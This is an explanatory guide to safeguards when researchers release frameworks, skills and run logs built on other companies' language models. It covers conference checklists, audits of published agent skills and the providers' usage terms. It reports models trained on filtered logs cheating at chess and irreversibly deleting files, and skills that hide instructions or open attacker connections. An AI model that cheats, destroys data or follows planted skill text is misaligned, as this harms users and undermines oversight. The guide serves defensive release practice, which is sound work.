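# Safeguards for releasing research systems built on other companies' language models

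## What the release question asks

Many of the systems that AI researchers publish use an existing language model trained by another company or group. The researchers write code and instructions that apply the model to a task, then release the code along with the output of their runs. When a conference asks how they guard the release against misuse, they often answer that it adds no model weights or scraped data, that the model maker's restrictions still apply to anyone who uses the system, and that anyone can inspect every file.

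The answer mostly concerns where the model came from, and all of it could be true whether or not the release needs further safeguards. To judge whether the release could do harm, a reviewer also has to know what the other files do and whether the maker's restrictions still restrict the model at all once someone runs it through the new system.

### Models, frameworks and artifacts

A language model takes in text and produces text, and its weights are the learned numbers that determine its output. The provider is the company or group that trained the model and offers it to others. A hosted model stays on the servers of the provider or a reseller, and people use it through an account. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run on their own machines.

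The difference decides who can still step in after a release. The provider of a hosted model can block a request or close an account. With open weights that option is gone: nobody can recall them once they are out, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). (A licence may still forbid some uses on paper.)

Two of the provider's protections that matter from the start are refusals and the usage policy. In a refusal, the model declines a harmful request, as it learned to do in training. The usage policy lists the uses that the provider forbids or allows only under certain conditions, and it binds the people who use the provider's service. An inherited safeguard is a protection of this kind that still works when someone uses the model through another group's software. The usual answer assumes that the protections do still work, which can be checked.

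The other group's software is the framework, which is the code, prompts and tools that turn a model into a working system. Papers also call it a harness or a scaffold. The framework sends the model a prompt and reads the reply. If the reply contains a tool call, which is a structured request to run some code or send a message, the framework carries it out and returns the result to the model. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly distinguishes an AI model, the engine, from an AI system, which combines models with parts such as user interfaces or content filters. By that definition, a content filter is part of the system, not the model, so people who build their own system around the same model may not get the filter.

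Some frameworks also save what worked as skills, which are small programs or sets of instructions that the framework can reuse. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) covers skills in which an instruction file tells the model when to use the skill and how to build the command that runs it. The framework then runs the command on the user's machine with the user's privileges, so the command can read, change or delete whatever the user can. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026) defines a skill as a package without task-specific weights that runs unchanged on any capable harness. A skill that one provider's model wrote can therefore run under another provider's model, and a script inside it may need no model at all.

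Running a framework produces run logs, which are saved records of the requests a model received, the text it wrote and the actions it took. An artifact is any item in a release, whether code, prompts, skills, run logs, data or settings.

### The example framework

The example framework is an invented system that uses a hosted model to write small programs for everyday computing tasks, tests each program, and stores the ones that work as skills. Its developers release the code, the prompts, 400 skills and 2,000 run logs. The framework calls the hosted model by default, but users can switch to an open-weight model on a local machine by changing one setting.

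These authors trained no model and scraped no data, so the usual answer about weights and scraped data is correct here. The rest of their answer is weaker. The hosted model's provider can't block requests that a user sends to a local model, because it never sees them. The 400 skills are finished programs that run without further requests to the hosted model. Inspection is also a limited safeguard, because 2,000 logs are a lot to read and anyone who can inspect the programs can also run them.

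### Question 11 of the NeurIPS checklist

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest AI conferences, requires every submission to include a checklist of sixteen questions. Question 11 is its version of the release question. The blank checklist is in the conference's paper template (NeurIPS, 2026). Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" to each question and add a justification of one or two sentences, even for "N/A". Reviewers see the answers, and the final checklist appears with the published paper. Answering "no" or "N/A" is not normally grounds for rejection.

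Question 11 on this form is whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of "data or models that have a high risk for misuse", such as pre-trained language models, image generators and scraped datasets. According to the guidance, authors who release a high-risk or dual-use model (one that can be used for harm as well as good) should keep some control over its use, for instance through usage guidelines, access restrictions or safety filters. Authors who scraped a dataset from the internet should describe how they kept unsafe images out of it. NeurIPS acknowledges that effective safeguards are hard to provide and that many papers don't need them, but it encourages authors to make a good-faith effort.

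The guide on the conference website words the question differently. As of April 2026, NeurIPS used the guide to ask authors whether they had safeguards in place for "models with a high risk for misuse", with pretrained language models as the only example. This question doesn't mention data, although the advice on scraped datasets still appears below it. It is also about whether safeguards exist, while the question on the form is about whether the paper describes them. Authors are better off working from the form, since that version appears with the paper.

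Neither wording mentions frameworks, code, prompts or skills. The example framework's authors can read the web version literally and conclude that it does not apply to them, because they release no model. That conclusion is harder to reach from the form, because its word "data" plausibly covers the 2,000 run logs and perhaps the skills. Answering "No scraped data" does not settle the question, because the form gives scraped datasets only as an example of risky data.

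For question 11, the form defines "N/A" as meaning that "the paper poses no such risks". "Such risks" could mean the risks of releasing a dangerous model or dataset, or more broadly any risk of misuse. The grammar favours the narrower reading. Even on that reading, "N/A" is a claim about risk, and the absence of new weights is at most one reason to believe it. Better support would be evidence about added risk, the harm that a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with the bare model and other available tools. Authors disagree about which answer fits. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) answers "N/A", while *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) answers "yes", and both justifications rely on the absence of a new model and on the original providers' terms.

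### What "N/A" leaves open

Suppose the example framework answers "N/A" to question 11 and no reviewer objects. Four neighbouring questions on the form still need answers, and "N/A" means something different for each.

| Question | Subject | Meaning of "N/A" on the form | The example framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Conformity with the Code of Ethics | The authors have not reviewed the Code | The Code applies to it as to any submission |
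| 10 | Positive and negative societal impacts | The work has no societal impact, and the authors should explain why | It runs model-written programs on users' machines |
| 12 | Credit, licences and terms for existing assets | The paper uses no existing assets | It relies on a hosted model and supports an open-weight one |
| 13 | Documentation of new assets | The paper releases no new assets | It releases code, prompts, 400 skills and 2,000 run logs |

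"N/A" is plainly wrong for questions 12 and 13. Part of the usual answer also fits more naturally under question 12, where NeurIPS asks whether the authors named the provider's terms and kept to them. A "yes" there does not establish whether those terms restrain other people who later download the framework.

For question 13, NeurIPS wants documentation that covers the licence and limitations of whatever authors release. *SkillCenter* (2026), a paper about a real library of skills, gives one example of such documentation. It states that the library's pipeline filters for quality, not safety, and does not screen for hostile instructions or exposed credentials. It advises against using the library in autonomous settings without a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can touch) unless someone adds the missing screening and guardrails. The library also keeps a quality-controlled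 set of 114,565 skills separate from unscreened community bundles. Unlike the example framework, the library includes material from the web, but the paper stresses the hazard of agents executing the skills, which the example framework shares.

Question 10 leaves more room for argument. NeurIPS expects many papers to be foundational research, and it asks authors to point out a negative application only where there is a direct path to one. Researchers who publish a generic algorithm for training neural networks, for example, need not discuss deepfakes. The example framework's developers might claim the same exemption for a general-purpose tool. That claim has some force for the bare code but less for the 400 skills, each of which already performs a specific task. The guidance also covers harm from wrong results in intended use, so a skill that deletes the wrong files while tidying a folder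 would count, even with no attacker involved.

Question 9 concerns the Code of Ethics. In its section on security, NeurIPS asks researchers to consider whether applications could open security vulnerabilities or cause serious accidents in the real world. If so, they should take concrete steps to "recommend or implement" protections. This duty depends on what an application might do, whether or not the researchers trained a model, so it clearly covers a framework that runs model-written programs on its users' computers. Since a recommendation can suffice, clear instructions to run the framework only inside a sandbox might largely meet the duty.

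The Code also bears on the claim that everything is open to inspection. NeurIPS's listed measures against harm include access to artifacts for outside scrutiny and auditing and, separately, responsible release. Publishing readable code helps with access, but it does not show that the authors have thought about responsible release.

NeurIPS (2026) warns reviewers in its main-track handbook that submitted code may contain security vulnerabilities, and recommends running it in a container, a virtual machine or a cloud instance cut off from the network. So the conference already treats code as a possible source of harm, at least to its reviewers. The handbook's examples of a clear ethics concern include failing to discuss the dual-use implications of a method; whether to request a revision or reject the paper is then discretionary. NeurIPS also reserves the right to investigate breaches of the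 Code after publication, and penalties may include revoking a paper's publication status.

### Where the questions came from

NeurIPS added these requirements in stages, starting with a reproducibility checklist in 2019. In 2020, the organisers told authors to include a section on the broader impact of their work, good and bad. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) describe the first round in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*. Reviewers could flag papers for ethical concerns, and 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a pool of ethics advisers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition of changes. Prunkl and colleagues worried that the statements could become a box-ticking exercise and create a false sense of security where authors understate or omit risks. They also noted that authors write the statements after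 the research is complete. This is less of a problem for releases, because authors can still change their files before publishing them.

The program chairs replaced the stand-alone section with the checklist in 2021. They wanted to place a minimal burden on authors, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors could mark an inapplicable question "n/a" "without much additional work". The 2026 form requires a sentence or two of justification, which is still not much work but gives reviewers a reason they can test.

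The Code of Ethics followed in time for the 2023 conference. *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, by Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, refers to releasing "ML models and datasets" more purposefully, and the guidance under question 11 repeats the Code's sentence on high-risk models almost word for word. The question is probably so narrow because its drafters had models and datasets in mind. Other NeurIPS documents use broader terms. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) refer to the negative impacts of a "research artifact or application". NeurIPS (2026) has a category of "reusable executable artifacts" in its track on evaluations and datasets, which would fit many frameworks. If such an artifact is a paper's main contribution, the authors must release the code when they submit. However, that rule is meant to ensure access, and it adds no question about misuse.

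### The ACL checklist

Researchers who work on language often submit to the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) instead, through a shared reviewing service called ACL Rolling Review. Its checklist is based largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist, but the wording suits frameworks better. ACL Rolling Review asks whether authors used or created scientific artifacts, which include code, data, models and "other artifacts". The example framework clearly qualifies, so its authors then answer questions about licences and terms, intended use, personal or offensive content, and documentation.

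Two of these bear directly on the usual answer. First, authors must state the intended use of the artifacts they create and whether it is compatible with the conditions under which they got access to the originals. For the example framework, they would have to compare the hosted model's terms with what they now let other people do with its output. Second, they must describe how they checked their data for information that identifies people. For 2,000 run logs, that means searching for names, user names and phone numbers that the requests may have contained.

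The ACL list has no dedicated question on safeguards. Question A2, which every submission must answer, is about potential risks, and the guidance suggests that authors explain how their systems are meant to work and how to protect them against misuse. Because the guidance refers to "systems", the question appears to apply even to authors who release a framework without a model.

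## List everything in the release and inspect it

An inventory lists every artifact in the release and notes what each one does without the provider's model, what private or secret information it may contain, and whether a person can read it. The usual answer covers only the absence of weights and scraped data.

Authors should make the list from the package that users will download, because they may not remember everything in it. Research code accumulates leftovers such as cached replies, notebooks that still show old output, and settings files containing someone's account key. If the release includes the version history, a key that the authors deleted will still be in the earlier versions.

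An inventory of the example framework might look like this.

| Artifact | What it does without the provider's model | Private or secret matter it may hold | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Runs commands and stores skills for whatever model the user connects | Account keys, addresses of internal servers | Yes |
| Prompts | Nothing alone, but they can instruct another model | Names or requests copied in as examples | Yes, apart from any invisible characters |
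| 400 skills | Run as ordinary programs | User names in folder paths, keys copied from the test machine | Yes, about 16,000 lines |
| 2,000 run logs | Nothing alone, but they can train another model | Requests, contents of opened files, keys that a command printed | Yes, but there are a lot of them |
| Synthetic data | No separate files; the logs can serve as such data | Same as the logs | Same as the logs |
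| Small trained add-ons | None in the release | None | Not applicable |
| Default settings | Choose the model; one change sends all requests to a local one | Account names, server addresses | Yes, a few lines |

Synthetic data is data that a model or program generated. The example framework has no folder labeled "synthetic data", but its logs are mostly model-written text, so entering only "none" in this row would be inaccurate.

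An adapter is a small trained add-on, a file of learned numbers that changes how an existing model behaves. Releasing one means releasing weights, however small the file, and nobody can tell what an adapter does by reading the numbers.

### How "no weights and no data" can mislead

Suppose one of the 400 skills gathers the passwords saved in a browser so that the user can move them to a password manager. When the hosted model wrote that skill, the provider could have blocked the request. After the release, the skill gathers passwords on any computer where someone runs it, and the provider has no account to close. This is true even though the authors added no weights.

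The run logs are data in a more ordinary sense. Each log pairs a request with the actions that the model took, and developers use such records to train one model to imitate another, a practice called distillation. It doesn't take many records. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained models on between 64 and 245 short logs each in their main experiment, and on average this made the models much more likely to delete things. The example framework's authors are releasing 2,000 logs. (Some providers forbid training on their models' output, but a prohibition doesn't make the files any less usable for it.)

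One way to handle such records is to publish evidence about them without their text. In *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning*, Li (2026) studied how changes in the way a problem is presented lead open-weight models into errors. Li's release policy keeps the raw model responses out of the recommended public package until someone has reviewed whether the models' terms allow redistribution. The package contains the problems, settings, scripts, summaries, and cleaned records with each prompt and a hash of the response, which is a short fingerprint computed from its text. Anyone who later obtains a response can use the hash to confirm that it is the one Li scored, but can't practically rebuild a long response from the hash.

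Outsiders can therefore reproduce the paper's tables and counts, but they need Li's private archive or a fresh run to read what the models wrote. A fresh run may not match, because for the earliest experiments Li recorded only the models' names, not their exact revisions. Li openly accepts this limitation and answers "no" to the NeurIPS question on open access to data and code. Li adopted the policy because of licensing, not misuse, and answers "N/A" to question 11. The same packaging would still suit authors worried about private information in their logs.

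### Three meanings of "open to inspection"

When authors say that everything they release is open to inspection, they may mean that a person could read it. A reviewer may think they mean that someone has read it, or that a reader would notice anything dangerous. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Even plain-text files can contain instructions that a person reading them would miss. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited published skills and searched for instructions that skill authors had hidden in comments or invisible characters. A web page that displays a skill's instruction file normally omits such comments, but a model that receives the raw file gets all of it. The team also searched for scripts that store commands in encoded form and decode them only when they run, so a person can open the file without learning what it does.

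Whether anyone has read the files depends mostly on how long it takes. The 400 skills, at 40 lines each, come to 16,000 lines, which would take about 53 hours to read at 300 lines an hour. That rate is an assumption and may be too fast. The 2,000 logs, at five minutes each, would add another 167 hours. Few research teams will spend five or six working weeks on this before a deadline, so they will probably read a sample.

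A random sample can easily miss dangerous items when they are rare. Suppose that 4 of the 400 skills are dangerous and the authors read 50 at random. The chance that all four are among the 350 unread skills is (350/400) × (349/399) × (348/398) × (347/397), or about 58%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the authors would have to read 211 skills. If they find one, they have good reason to read all the rest, because a sample of 50 has only about a 1 in 4,600 chance of containing all four.

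Reading skills one at a time also misses problems that arise when skills are combined. One skill might collect a user's notes into a single file, and another might upload whatever is in a folder. Each is harmless alone, but an agent (a model that acts through tools) could upload the user's notes by running one after the other. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) treats such composite vulnerabilities as a problem alongside flaws within single skills. The example framework's 400 skills make 79,800 pairs, too many for people to read.

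Whether a reader would notice the danger depends on where it is. Liu, Chen and colleagues show a published skill whose description offers simple arithmetic, but line 32 of its script connects to an attacker's server and hands over control of the user's computer. A programmer who read the script would probably catch this, but someone who read only the description would not. Some attacks need no code. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a few lines of ordinary text in a skill file redirected an agent.

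### What audits of published skills found

Two large audits from 2026, both led by Yi Liu, give an idea of how often published skills contain problems. Their numbers are very different, for reasons that matter to anyone who wants to quote one.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, collected 42,447 skills from two public marketplaces in December 2025. After removing duplicates, near-empty files and skills whose source had disappeared, they scanned the remaining 31,132 using fixed rules for suspicious code and language-model classifiers for suspicious text. The scanner found at least one of 14 risky patterns in 26.1% of the skills. The most common group, found in 13.3%, involved ways of sending data off the user's machine. They rated 5.2% as high-severity, meaning they contained patterns that strongly suggest malice or create an immediate risk.

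The 26.1% figure covers a broad range of weaknesses, including deliberate theft, careless code and merely risky habits, such as failing to specify an exact version of an outside software library. It also includes some false alarms. In a hand-labelled test set, 86.7% of the scanner's alarms were correct, and it found 82.5% of the real cases. Security-testing skills had the highest rate, 67.4%, partly because a tool for testing defences resembles an attack.

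In a narrower audit, Liu, Chen and colleagues looked only for skills that were malicious on purpose. They gathered 98,380 skills in January 2026 and used pattern matching, with help from a language model, to pick out 4,287 suspects. They ran each suspect in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and watched whether it tried to send them anywhere. Of the suspects, 762 behaved suspiciously. Two researchers reviewed those by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the whole collection. A single actor was behind more than half of the 157.

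That figure is closer to a minimum than an estimate. The team never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and each test run lasted at most 60 seconds, so a skill that waits two minutes before acting would have appeared harmless.

Running the skills made the results trustworthy. According to Liu, Chen and colleagues, at most 1.1% of the skills flagged by the best method that only scanned the files were malicious, against 99.6% of those flagged by their full procedure. The 86.7% in the other audit is consistent with this, because that audit counted an alarm as correct if the skill had any of the listed weaknesses, and it is much easier to detect that a program reads account keys than to work out why.

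Other audits report an even wider range of results. *SkillProbe* (2026) covers the 2,500 most-downloaded skills on ClawHub, another registry, and reports that only 9.9% passed with no findings, while 30.4% carried potential risks. These proportions were about the same at every level of popularity, so download counts can't replace inspection. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco figure that attackers had planted over 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, roughly 20% of the registry. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of threats among published skills, scanned all of ClawHub and confirmed 76 malicious payloads by hand, but its team didn't have time to review everything the scanner had flagged.

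None of these rates transfers directly to the example framework. Anyone can submit to a public registry, including criminals, whereas the 400 skills all come from one model working for one research team, so deliberate malice should be much rarer among them. But a model, like a person, can carelessly write a script that deletes too much or requests more access than it needs. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that the odds of a weakness were about twice as high for skills with scripts as for skills made only of instructions, and every skill in the example framework is a script.

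After Liu, Chen and colleagues reported their 157 cases, the registries removed all of them. Inspection reduced harm, but only because somebody had the power to take the skills down. Removal from a registry also doesn't delete copies that people have already installed. Inspection alone doesn't restrict anyone's use of a file, and a stranger who discovers that a released skill collects passwords may want to use it for that. Inspection is therefore most useful to authors before publication, when they can still fix or drop a file.

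### Subliminal learning

Experiments suggest that even a careful reader can't always find the danger in model-written data. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data that has no apparent connection with the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría independently repeated part of the work in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026).

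The experiment starts with a "teacher", a model that researchers instruct to love, for example, owls. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers and discard any reply that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers. They then train a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists, and a control student on lists from a teacher without the instruction. Finally, they ask both students neutral questions, such as which animal is their favourite. In both the original experiments and the replication, students often came to share their teacher's preference.

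Some of the shifts are very large. When van der Weijden and colleagues used a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, the student named Trump in about 78% of its answers to the matching question, compared with 0.06% for the control. They also tested whether a preference could be detected in the numbers. A simple classifier that compared lists from a teacher that favoured pandas with ordinary lists scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing, and a human reader would hardly do better.

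Run logs are more commonly released than numbers, so the experiment by Dang and colleagues is the most relevant to frameworks. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, to favour deletion, then used it as a teacher to write 400 short plans for safe tasks such as listing directories. They discarded every plan that contained a word like "remove" or "purge" or named a destructive tool, and trained student models on the rest.

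They then gave the students ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, along with tools to delete or archive it. The students chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. A control student, whose teacher had learned the same tasks with reversible actions, did so in 6.9%, so part of the gap did not come from the teacher's habit. The terse style of the plans had apparently taught the control student to act at once. In a more realistic test with several steps and working tools, the students irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the control student and 6.4% for the original model.

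Dang and colleagues also had a second language model read the filtered plans and flag any hint of deletion. In a trial run, it had caught all five destructive plans. Out of 1,200 plans, it removed one, a plain purge command that the word filter had missed. The students' average destructive rate did not fall afterwards. That average is rough, because the three students trained under the main set-up ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%. When a task explicitly forbade deletion, the students nearly always complied.

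Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) extended the effect to more complex behaviour in *Beyond Owls*. They trained students on number lists from a teacher that cheated at a computer chess task. The students cheated in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for control students. In another test, students partly learned a hidden trigger. They answered in French on 23.5% of prompts that contained a woman's name from the teacher's training, and never when the name was a man's.

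### When the effect failed

Subliminal learning is real but patchy, and the conditions under which it fails say a good deal about which releases should worry about it.

The match between teacher and student matters most. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on text from a Qwen model that was good at counting letters, the student scored 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%. A student copied from the Qwen model itself had improved from 27.3% to 59.8%. Transfer between different models can still happen. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small models and counted a trial as a success if the student beat every control. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of trials in one model family succeeded, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points in preference for the target animal. Between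 two different families, 14% succeeded, with a typical gain of 2.5 points.

Some models hardly respond at all. The replication by van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral 8B, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found none in Llama 3.1. But the model that acquired the deletion habit from run logs was also a Llama 3.1 model, so a model that resists one kind of data can apparently still be affected by another.

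Test results also depend on the instructions that accompany the question. Nief and colleagues trained a student model to favour wolves while its standing instructions described it as ChatGPT. It named wolves 97.9% of the time with those instructions and 13.0% without them, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%. A tester who leaves out the original instructions could easily conclude that the data is clean.

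The effect also depends on the training method and the amount of data. Nief and colleagues saw it when they trained a small adapter (LoRA is a common method for this) but not when they adjusted all of the model's weights, so they called it an artifact of adapters. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected this in November. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, the resulting cat preference was 87% with the smallest adapter and 3% with full training. With 500,000 lists, full training also passed on the preference strongly. The same file can therefore be harmless to one user but not to another, depending on how much of this data each has and what they do with it.

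Some traits, such as a love of raccoons or giraffes, failed to transfer in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). Researchers also couldn't induce these traits by pushing the model's internal activity in a fixed direction. The evidence on hidden triggers is mixed. Dang and colleagues taught a teacher to delete things only after a certain phrase, and none of its students learned to do this. The French trigger did transfer, but mainly when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. When students learned from the written text alone, Dubiński and colleagues needed 4.5 million number lists and got a rate of 17.0% at best.

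The risk is low for the example framework because of where its logs came from and how people are likely to use them. The logs come from a hosted model whose weights are not public, so people who train on them will mostly be training a different model. Nobody deliberately gave the hosted model a hidden habit. The fact that anyone can read the logs has little to do with the low risk. The risk would be higher if the authors had made the logs with the open-weight model that the framework supports, since users can train that same model, or if the logs recorded word probabilities, which authors can leave out.

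### Remedies for the limits of inspection

The easiest remedy is a manifest, a file with one entry for each item in the inventory. An entry for a skill might record that the skill renames photographs by date, changes files only in the folder the user picks, and needs no network access, and that one of the authors read it on a given day. It would also include the file's hash, so that users can check whether their copy is the one described. If nobody has read the skill, the entry should record that too. A reviewer can then see how much of the release has been inspected, rather than just made open to inspection.

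The next step is to run automatic scans, which make the reading manageable. One kind searches for keys, passwords and personal details, and authors should run it over the logs and version history as well as the current code. Another kind looks for risky behaviour in skills. Cisco and NVIDIA publish open scanners of this kind, which *Scan Before You Install* cites.

If a scanner flagged 26% of the example framework's skills, the authors would have about 104 to read, which would take 14 hours instead of 53. A scanner that finds 82.5% of real cases would catch all four dangerous skills only about 46% of the time, but it would miss all four less than 0.1% of the time. Reading 50 skills at random would miss all four 58% of the time. These scanner figures assume that the misses are independent, which may well be wrong, since the scanner is likely to miss skills written by the same model for the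 same reasons. It makes sense to read everything the scanner flags and a random sample of the rest.

A second scanner may help, because scanners often flag different sets of skills, according to a comparison of several in *Context Matters* (2026). The paper also argues for looking at the repository around a skill, because code that seems suspicious alone can have an obvious purpose there. A team releasing its own code already knows that purpose, so it should be able to dismiss false alarms faster than an outside auditor.

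Neither reading nor scanning the run logs can rule out a hidden trait, so a provenance record is the better tool. It lists which model and version produced each log, the standing instructions the model was given, and what the authors filtered out afterwards. The experiments suggest that these details determine whether a trait can pass to a new model. If someone later discovers a bad habit in one version of the model, users can also look up which files that version produced. Dang and colleagues also recommend testing how both teacher and student behave on ambiguous tasks. That is a lot to ask of authors who publish logs only as evidence for a paper, but it seems fair when they offer the logs as training data.

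Signed versions help users detect tampering after publication. Liu, Wang and colleagues include in their list of threats an attacker who takes over a harmless skill, for instance by breaking into its author's account. With a digital signature, users can confirm that the holder of the authors' private key approved this exact file. The authors should keep the key somewhere other than the account that hosts the code, or an intruder may get both. A signature doesn't show that a skill is safe, because authors can sign a dangerous one too.

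The most thorough remedy is to leave the 400 skills out and let users regenerate them from the code and prompts. The provider then gets another chance to refuse each user's requests, unless the user has switched to a local model. However, every user has to pay for the model calls, and the new skills will differ from the ones in the paper, more so once the provider updates or retires the model. Users also have to check the new skills themselves, since nobody has read them. A reasonable compromise is to publish the few dozen skills that the paper's results depend on, after reading every one, and to supply the code for the rest.

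## Read the providers' terms and the model licences

The usual answer also relies on the provider's restrictions, which supposedly still bind anyone who uses the release. For a hosted model, the restrictions are in a contract with the account holder, while for an open-weight model they are in the licence that comes with the weights, and some licences have hardly any.

### Who has agreed to what

Software usually reaches a hosted model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Each request carries an API key, a secret code that identifies the account. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover the API for its Claude models, make the account holder responsible for all activity under the account.

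If the example framework asks each user for a key, each user has a contract with the provider and is responsible for their own runs. The authors are responsible for the runs behind their paper, but they aren't a party to anyone else's contract and can't enforce it.

If a public demo runs on the authors' own API key, its visitors count as the authors' users, and Anthropic can suspend the authors' access because of what a visitor does. If a third party sues Anthropic over a visitor's breach of the usage policy, the authors have to defend Anthropic and pay any judgment. The contract limits most damages to a year's fees, but that limit does not apply here. A small research group might reasonably decide not to run such a demo.

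Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including people who reach Claude through a cloud provider or through someone else's software. That covers nearly everyone who runs a framework with Claude behind it. It does not cover a person who downloads the example framework's password-gathering skill and runs it on someone else's laptop, because that person submits nothing to Anthropic. (Criminal law is another matter.)

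The authors did submit inputs when the model wrote that skill, so the policy applied to them. It forbids using Claude to create or distribute malware, or to create tools for monitoring devices without the owner's permission. A program that moves a person's own passwords to a password manager is neither malware nor a monitoring tool. The authors could therefore have followed every rule and still released something that a stranger can abuse without breaking the policy.

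### The clauses that matter to a framework

The current version of Anthropic's Usage Policy took effect on November 12, 2026. According to the company's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes clarify existing rules, with new examples for the longer and more independent work that Claude now does.

One clause requires users to ensure that the agents they "build or deploy" comply with the policy, including in whatever those agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. If the example framework breaks into a server during a run, the person running it can't excuse the breach by saying that the model chose the command.

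The meaning of "build" is less clear for authors whose framework other people run. The authors built the agent and use Claude themselves, so a literal reading could make them responsible for a stranger's run. The contract, however, makes each customer responsible for their own account, which suggests that the stranger would be responsible. This second reading seems more natural, but authors who design a framework around a forbidden use shouldn't rely on it.

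The clause on training affects run logs because they contain the model's outputs. Anthropic's usage policy forbids users to train an AI model on Claude's outputs without prior authorization, and gives distillation as an example. The commercial terms have a narrower ban on using the service to build competing products, including competing models. A team that uses Claude's replies to train a small program to sort the team's email probably isn't competing with anyone, but it still needs permission under the usage policy.

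Customers nevertheless own their outputs under the commercial terms, and neither ban stops them from publishing a log as evidence for a paper. The purpose of publication matters more, because Anthropic also forbids customers to support a third party's attempt to train a competing model. Advertising 2,000 logs as "training data for agents" comes much closer to doing that than putting the same files in an appendix.

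Someone who downloads the logs and has never held an Anthropic account has not agreed to these terms. The paper may mention the training ban, but that does not make this person a party to the contract.

Many people pay for a monthly Claude subscription and would like to use it with a framework instead of paying separately for the API. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) govern those subscriptions, while the commercial terms govern API keys. The usage policy forbids unauthorized reselling or proxying of access (passing other people's requests through to the model), including by services that route requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent which program is making them. A framework that uses the login of Anthropic's own app and imitates that app violates this policy, and users who follow its installation guide could lose their accounts. A framework can avoid this problem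 by asking for an API key and identifying itself accurately.

Anthropic also requires human review of high-risk advice and decisions in fields such as law, medicine, finance and employment. A qualified person with the authority to change the advice must review it meaningfully before it reaches someone who might rely on it. The recipient must also know that AI helped to produce it. General information and internal drafting that isn't the final recommendation are exempt.

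The list includes everyday computing tasks such as preparing a tax return for someone to sign and ranking job applicants, and either could plausibly turn up among 400 skills. The policy also has an awkward exemption for applying a fixed rule or formula where the model exercises no judgment about the individual. If Claude works out a person's deductions during a run, a qualified person has to check them. But if Claude once wrote a tax program and the framework stored it as a skill, later runs of that program apply a fixed formula and probably need no review, even though a mistake in it would affect everyone who uses it.

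Authors who want to try harmful requests on a framework should ask the model's provider before they start. Anthropic's policy, for example, prohibits users from intentionally bypassing Claude's guardrails without prior authorization, including by jailbreaking (using prompts designed to get around refusals). The policy allows security research on systems that a person owns or has permission to test, but the hosted model is Anthropic's system.

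### How OpenAI's and Google's terms differ

OpenAI's 2025 *Services Agreement* forbids customers from using output to develop models that compete with the company's products, "except for a Permitted Exception". Such an exception might cover what OpenAI's 2023 *Business terms* allowed, which was developing models meant mainly to categorize, classify or organize data. Those terms would probably have permitted the email sorter that would need authorization from Anthropic. As of 2025, Google's additional terms for the Gemini API, which provides access to its main models, also barred customers from developing competing models, not models in general.

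OpenAI also forbids customers from buying, selling or transferring API keys. This affects peer review, because authors sometimes want to send reviewers a working key to try the system. They can share recorded outputs or a small demo instead, although they are still responsible for what happens in the demo.

The companies have similar aims on professional advice but set different limits. A 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies*, since replaced, barred tailored legal or medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", as well as unsolicited safety testing. Google's prohibited-use policy of December 2024 required human supervision for automated decisions that seriously harm a person's rights in areas such as employment and healthcare. Google's Gemini API terms ruled out medical advice altogether.

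These differences make the statement "the provider's terms apply" incomplete for a framework that supports several providers. A user who changes one setting may move from a ban on unauthorized training to a ban on training competitors, and from permission for medical advice with a doctor's review to a ban on medical advice. Comparisons can help authors find the relevant clauses. Terms.Law, a site about legal terms, compares Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's terms, but its author advises readers to confirm everything in the live documents, which is also good advice for the 2025 texts above.

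### Licences for open-weight models

The most common licences for open-weight models, such as the MIT licence and Apache 2.0, are permissive. They let people use, change and pass on a model for any purpose, including a harmful one.

Permissive licences require anyone who redistributes the work to include the full licence text and keep the copyright notices, as Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) explain in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*. Apache 2.0 also requires people to document their changes and reproduce the NOTICE file, if the original has one.

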